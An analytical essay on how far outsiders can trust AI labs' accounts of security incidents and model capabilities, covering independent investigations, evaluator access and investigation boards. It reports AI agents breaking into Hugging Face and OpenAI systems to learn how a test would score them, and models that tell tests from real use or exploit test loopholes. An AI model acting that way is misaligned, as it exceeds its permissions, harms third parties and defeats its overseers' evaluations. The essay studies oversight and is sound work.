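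Cherny may have meant that other safeguards, such as asking the user before a risky action, stop most of the attacks that get past the model. This could well be true, but a benchmark of the model can't show it. Anthropic would need to test the whole product or count successful attacks on real users. The result does support the narrower claim that Opus 5 resisted 98% of the time against an attacker with 15 attempts.

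### How tests and experts understate ability

Rohlf's criticism of the 2024 experiment was sound, but the title of his reply, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, is now badly out of date. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over Artifactory by exploiting flaws that OpenAI had not known about, with no description of the flaws to guide them.

Test scores can go out of date just as fast. On CyberGym, an academic test of how well models find flaws, scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. The reports that maintainers receive also improved. Stenberg had complained for years about worthless AI-generated reports, but he dates what he calls "high quality chaos" to about March 2026. His earlier complaints were accurate but out of date by that summer. An assessment of what models can't do therefore needs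 a date and the name of the model.

Even a new test can miss a model's ability if it allows too few attempts. In 2025 Sean Heelan, who had exposed the invented bug in Jason Clinton's 2024 example, ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on Linux kernel code containing a flaw he already knew about. The model found the flaw in eight runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the model once would most likely have concluded that it could not find the flaw, while 30 independent runs would have a 92% chance of finding it at least once. But more runs also produce more false alarms. Heelan counted 28 in his 100 runs, so 30 runs would produce about eight.

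The choice of target can have a similar effect. Mythos had little left to find in curl, which Stenberg and others had checked with many tools for years. Most software has been checked far less thoroughly. A short list of findings also doesn't prove that the code is free of other vulnerabilities. In October curl fixed 22 more, including its first of high severity since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). At least some were probably in the code that Mythos scanned in May. And the curl scans tested only whether Mythos could find flaws, while Cheng and colleagues were more worried about its ability to exploit them.

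Rating bugs one at a time can also make them look less dangerous than they are together. According to Epoch AI, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could chain several low-severity bugs into a serious attack. A maintainer who correctly rates each of three bugs as low-severity may not see that an attacker could use one to get in, another to gain more permissions and the third to reach the data.

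KIberblick points out that Anthropic's public figures for Glasswing also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. Nobody outside those companies knows how many such flaws there are, so they can't support a claim that Glasswing succeeded, but critics shouldn't assume there are none.

Finally, the model may behave differently in a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They also write that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, which can raise a score without any increase in ability. A lab that doesn't read the test transcripts can't tell whether either has happened.

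### Do reports by security specialists hold up better?

No one appears to have systematically compared published claims by security specialists with those by other authors. The individual cases include both. Model trainers wrote the ROME paper, but Anthropic's espionage report came from a specialist team, and people from a cybersecurity research group and a security company wrote the withdrawn ransomware paper. Arp and colleagues found the pitfalls they describe in papers that had passed review at leading security conferences. A background in security evidently does not stop people from overclaiming, especially when their employer benefits from the claim.

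Specialists seem to help when their job is to check findings before anyone else sees them. Engineers at the security company Aisle worked on curl with AI tools for about a year, which led to 35 CVEs. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Aisle's total is far higher than OSS Scanner's five low-severity vulnerabilities, but Aisle started earlier, when curl had more flaws left to find, and had much longer to look. Stenberg also doesn't say how many reports Aisle submitted to get its 35 CVEs.

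Anthropic could make a better comparison with records it already has. By November, maintainers had received 1,862 of its reports after review by outside security firms and 3,225 directly. If Anthropic published the maintainers' verdicts for each group, readers could see how many false alarms and inflated ratings the specialists had removed. But the groups also differ in other ways, since the firms mainly received findings that looked serious and some projects had asked for everything unchecked. To avoid this problem, Anthropic could take a few hundred new findings from projects that agree to take part, choose half at random for specialist review, and compare the maintainers' verdicts on the two halves.

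## What makes outsiders believe a lab's account of its own security?

Few outsiders see a lab's logs, so they have to judge its account of a security failure partly by who investigated and on what terms. Five conditions matter most. The investigators should understand the kind of evidence involved, have access to it, and be free to decide which questions to ask. The lab should not control what they publish. Employees who disagree with the official account need a safe way to say so.

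No lab has clearly met all five. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach is the most useful case because they published its terms along with their findings.

### Three investigators and six days

In the days after OpenAI admitted the breach, AI executives demanded more details. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research examine what its agents had done. METR is a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could cause severe harm, and Redwood studies how to control models that might misbehave.

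Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results four weeks later in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, a Redwood employee, was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, and spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

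The investigators disagreed with part of OpenAI's account. In July, OpenAI had said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The credits are a minor concern because METR could have covered the cost itself. By mid-August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its list of updates. METR depended more on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI raised the investigators' speed limit tenfold and turned off the safety filters that had obstructed their analysis.

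### Competence, and help from an unreliable analyst

The investigators were well suited to studying why the agents behaved that way, but there was too much evidence for them to read most of it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, the collection held roughly two billion words, and three people reading eight hours a day would have needed more than 20 years to finish it.

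They therefore left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could by hand. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that one analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and that the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made their summaries too charitable.

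GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Running another company's model on a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to either let the transcripts leave its systems or install an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face had done for its investigation.

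The AI analysis was unreliable, but it made an investigation of this size possible in six days. Conclusions the investigators could confirm from the original messages and transcripts deserve the most trust, and broad impressions of the agents' character deserve less.

### Access and scope

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some the investigators already had. The extra material led them to expand and revise their report considerably.

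They also tested whether the collection was complete by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a much better check than a company's assurance, but a sample of 100 leaves some doubt. If they had traced 98 of the messages, for example, the true share could plausibly be as low as 93%.

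METR published its own proposal for such investigations the day before the agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators should try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

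The table compares this proposal with what OpenAI allowed.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small parts missing |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
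| Remove parts of the training data and retrain, to find the cause | Out of scope |
| Judge the planned remedies | Out of scope |

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from June 26 to July 13. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's reason for starting on June 26 was that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, but the investigators could not check this.

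The terms also ruled out any judgement of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The June 27 alert fell within the dates covered, but the seven agreed questions did not cover the responders' advice to let the test continue. Security practitioners were most interested in this part of the story, as the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) suggests. Readers still have only OpenAI's account of its responders' and managers' decisions.

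### Was it independent?

Critics said it was not. One objected that OpenAI had insisted on very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. This critic wanted OpenAI to give a neutral body the access and editorial freedom that air-accident investigators have, or for Congress to require this after serious incidents.

The critics can cite the investigators' own disclosures. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. The investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement while drafting and editing.

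Wijk and colleagues still stand by their conclusions and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They argue that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and they credit OpenAI with answering questions openly while its staff were still working out what had happened. Evidence disappears and memories fade, so a body with full legal powers that arrived a year later might learn less about the agents than researchers brought in early.

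The investigators' answers to the seven questions can fairly be called independent, but OpenAI added one of the questions, so the choice of questions was not. The added question was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This is reasonable to ask, but the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has worked with Anthropic under several sets of terms. On October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

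Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training could be relied on. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, which is a good argument for letting reviewers see withheld material even when they can't publish it.

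Two weeks later, METR published an assessment based on far greater access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

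The review under the weaker terms had no redactions, while the one under better terms had many, probably because investigators with more access see more trade secrets. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence. A better one is whether the reviewers could state their conclusion freely and say how much of it rested on hidden evidence. METR could do both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

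Reviews can also change what a lab says. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and expected Anthropic to update the public report in line with the second version.

Anthropic went further on October 15, when it announced that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has. It also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

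In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had already argued in September that such an arrangement could not work. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. He also considers METR too small for the job, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

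The last objection is the hardest to answer. METR can recruit more people and keep people with close friends at a lab off that lab's reviews, but only a law or a binding contract could stop a company from ending an inconvenient arrangement. The critical October review is evidence against Gyges's suggestion that METR provides no meaningful check. METR's influence comes from what it publishes, and Anthropic would damage its reputation if it expelled the evaluators after a bad review.

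Giving evaluators near-employee access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an organisation with access to several labs is an attractive target, so a lab can reasonably ask how an evaluator protects what it learns.

Anthropic discovered the fourth incident through its preparations for METR's review of the break-ins by Anthropic's models, and describes it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR does not appear to have published any findings. The list of METR's work up to November 5 contains no report on these incidents, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the list also omits METR's August report on OpenAI.

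Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. An earlier outside review might have spared the company this embarrassment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, raised the letter in a list of criticisms, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better.

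### CrowdStrike and the lawyers

METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour, while the security firm CrowdStrike worked on the intrusion. OpenAI said on July 29 that CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's, and how others were affected. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in CrowdStrike "to validate key findings" and to help identify improvements.

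CrowdStrike has the forensic experience that the METR team lacked, so its involvement makes OpenAI's timeline more believable. But CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have published its own report, so readers don't know which findings it tested, whether it disagreed with any, or whether anyone asked it to judge the decision to keep the tests running.

American companies often have outside lawyers hire a forensic firm, such as CrowdStrike, to investigate a breach. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. If the firm works for the lawyers, its analysis may qualify for protection. The underlying facts aren't protected, so a company can't hide a server log by sending it to a lawyer.

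Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied the effects of this arrangement in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), drawing on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others. They found that lawyers often tell forensic firms not to put recommendations in writing, limit contact between the firm and the client's engineers, and refuse to share documents with insurers or regulators. As a result, the people repairing the network may never see a full explanation of what went wrong.

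A ruling against the bank Capital One encouraged this caution. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report on its 2019 breach to customers who were suing it. Mandiant already had a contract for such work, and the court was not persuaded that the report would have been much different without the lawsuits. Capital One had also shared the report with dozens of employees and several regulators. Other companies' lawyers could conclude that it is safest to have no written report, or to let very few people read it.

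If OpenAI's lawyers hired CrowdStrike, that could help explain why OpenAI described the attack minute by minute but gave no reason for the advice of June 27. A server log already exists, but an explanation of a poor decision could help someone suing the company. There is no direct evidence that lawyers shaped this part of the report, and OpenAI may not have found out why its staff gave that advice.

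Legal privilege is useful because people will not speak frankly to investigators if what they say may end up in court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting forensic work whether or not a lawyer is involved, in return for a duty to disclose specific evidence and analysis. An AI lab could voluntarily do something similar by keeping interviews confidential and publishing a signed statement in which the forensic firm lists the findings it tested and any it could not confirm.

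### Staff who disagree

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3. Simon (2026) later interviewed him for NPR in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its safeguards. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks that leading AI labs need the rigour of a nuclear plant and that OpenAI's rush from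 one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson is unusually well placed to comment on the published reports, because he knew what evidence lay behind them. But his complaint is about the company's culture and methods, and does not by itself show that any particular report was false. OpenAI's reply is also compatible with his complaint, because improving safeguards after every failure is the pattern he criticises.

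He could also speak publicly only as he left. Shortly before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported no connection between the two events. Companies have to protect secrets, especially details of unpatched flaws, but outsiders can't tell from a brief report whether someone was dismissed for leaking or for disagreeing. Other employees can't easily tell either, and some may keep quiet.

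OpenAI's September procedure lets employees appeal to senior leaders if they think the company should disclose an incident. An appeal outside the company would be more convincing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids retaliation against certain safety employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But the law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law might not protect a responder who reported a smaller intrusion, unless the company had also broken the law's other rules.

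Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap if employees could talk to them without a manager present. Investigators could also publish the views of staff who rejected the official conclusion, with their names removed.

### Investigation boards

Critics of the OpenAI investigation often have air accident investigations in mind. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents. It can compel companies to produce evidence, and it decides for itself what to examine and publish. It gets some of the expertise it needs from the manufacturer's and airline's engineers, who know the aircraft best, but it keeps control of the analysis. It does not let lawyers or insurers take part on a company's behalf.

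The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame, and US law bars using its conclusion about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Staff at the company involved can therefore help find the cause with less fear that the finding will be used against their employer in court. The law also restricts publication of cockpit voice recordings but allows the board to release relevant parts of the transcript, so even a powerful independent body withholds some evidence from the public.

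The former Cyber Safety Review Board's work was closer to the subject of AI labs' security. The US government set up the board in 2022, with members from government agencies and the security industry, to study major cyber incidents. It could not compel anyone to cooperate, but in a 2024 report it blamed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service on a series of avoidable errors by the company and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

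It also corrected the public record. Microsoft had published a theory that the attackers probably got a crucial signing key from a file created when a system crashed. After repeated questions from the board, Microsoft admitted it had never found such a file containing the key. Anthropic's September 2026 correction also came partly from preparing for an outside review.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. The board's history suggests that voluntary cooperation can produce a harsh and useful report, but that a body without a firm legal basis can disappear mid-investigation.

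The table compares the three models.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | AI researchers; CrowdStrike worked separately | Permanent investigators, with engineers from the companies involved | Officials and industry security experts |
| Access | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply | Legal power to demand evidence | Voluntary cooperation |
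| Scope | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | The board decides | Major incidents, including the victim's own failings |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board publishes, with legal limits on some material | The government published the reports |
| Staff who disagree | Outside the seven questions | A separate NASA programme takes confidential reports from aviation workers | No special protection |

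An AI board could not simply copy the NTSB. The law requires airliners to carry standard flight recorders, whereas labs decide which logs to keep. A major air-accident investigation often takes a year or more, and in that time a lab may replace its model several times. The NTSB partly avoids this problem by publishing a preliminary report within about a month. METR similarly suggests a narrow early investigation followed by a fuller one, and the August report on OpenAI shows that outsiders can complete the early part in four weeks.

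### The cryptography announcement

A lab's account can be credible even when the lab withholds nearly all the evidence. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

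This account has very little detail by the standards of the checklist for incident reports. Both companies also benefit from a reputation for powerful models, as critics of Anthropic's 2025 espionage report had pointed out. Still, there are good reasons to believe the central claim.

The strongest reason to believe the labs is that people with the relevant expertise have seen more than the public has. The labs reported the weaknesses to the US government, which referred to them in a warning on December 2. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Both governments employ codebreakers who can check this kind of mathematics. The British agency learned of the discovery from a US briefing, so its statement is a second opinion on the same evidence, not a separate discovery. No government agency appears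 to have confirmed the 2025 espionage campaign in this way.

The labs are also acting as if the claim were true. Both have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The new methods rely on different mathematics, and the labs say these methods don't have the same weaknesses. Such a rapid change is expensive, so a company would be unlikely to make it for publicity.

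The official messages were less consistent than the labs' statement. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) compares the December 2 notices. In one, the National Security Agency warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint notice, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be correct, because an attack that nobody can carry out today still threatens secrets that must be kept for decades, but readers had to work this out for themselves. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the labs and the government coordinated their statements.

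Other evidence could have supported the claim without helping attackers. The labs could have published a hash of their full findings, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so anyone could later check what they knew in December. If they could break an algorithm outright, they could also have recovered a secret chosen by an outside cryptographer, which would prove the ability without revealing the method. This demonstration would not work if the weakness reduces the computation an attack needs but still leaves the attack impractical.

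The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is increasingly confined to two labs and the officials they consult. Bitcoin owners, for example, cannot tell from the joint statement whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics that protects their coins. But the missing details would not change what most organisations should do, because the advice is to move to the new standards whichever algorithm is weak. The indicators missing from Anthropic's 2025 espionage report mattered more, because defenders needed them to act.
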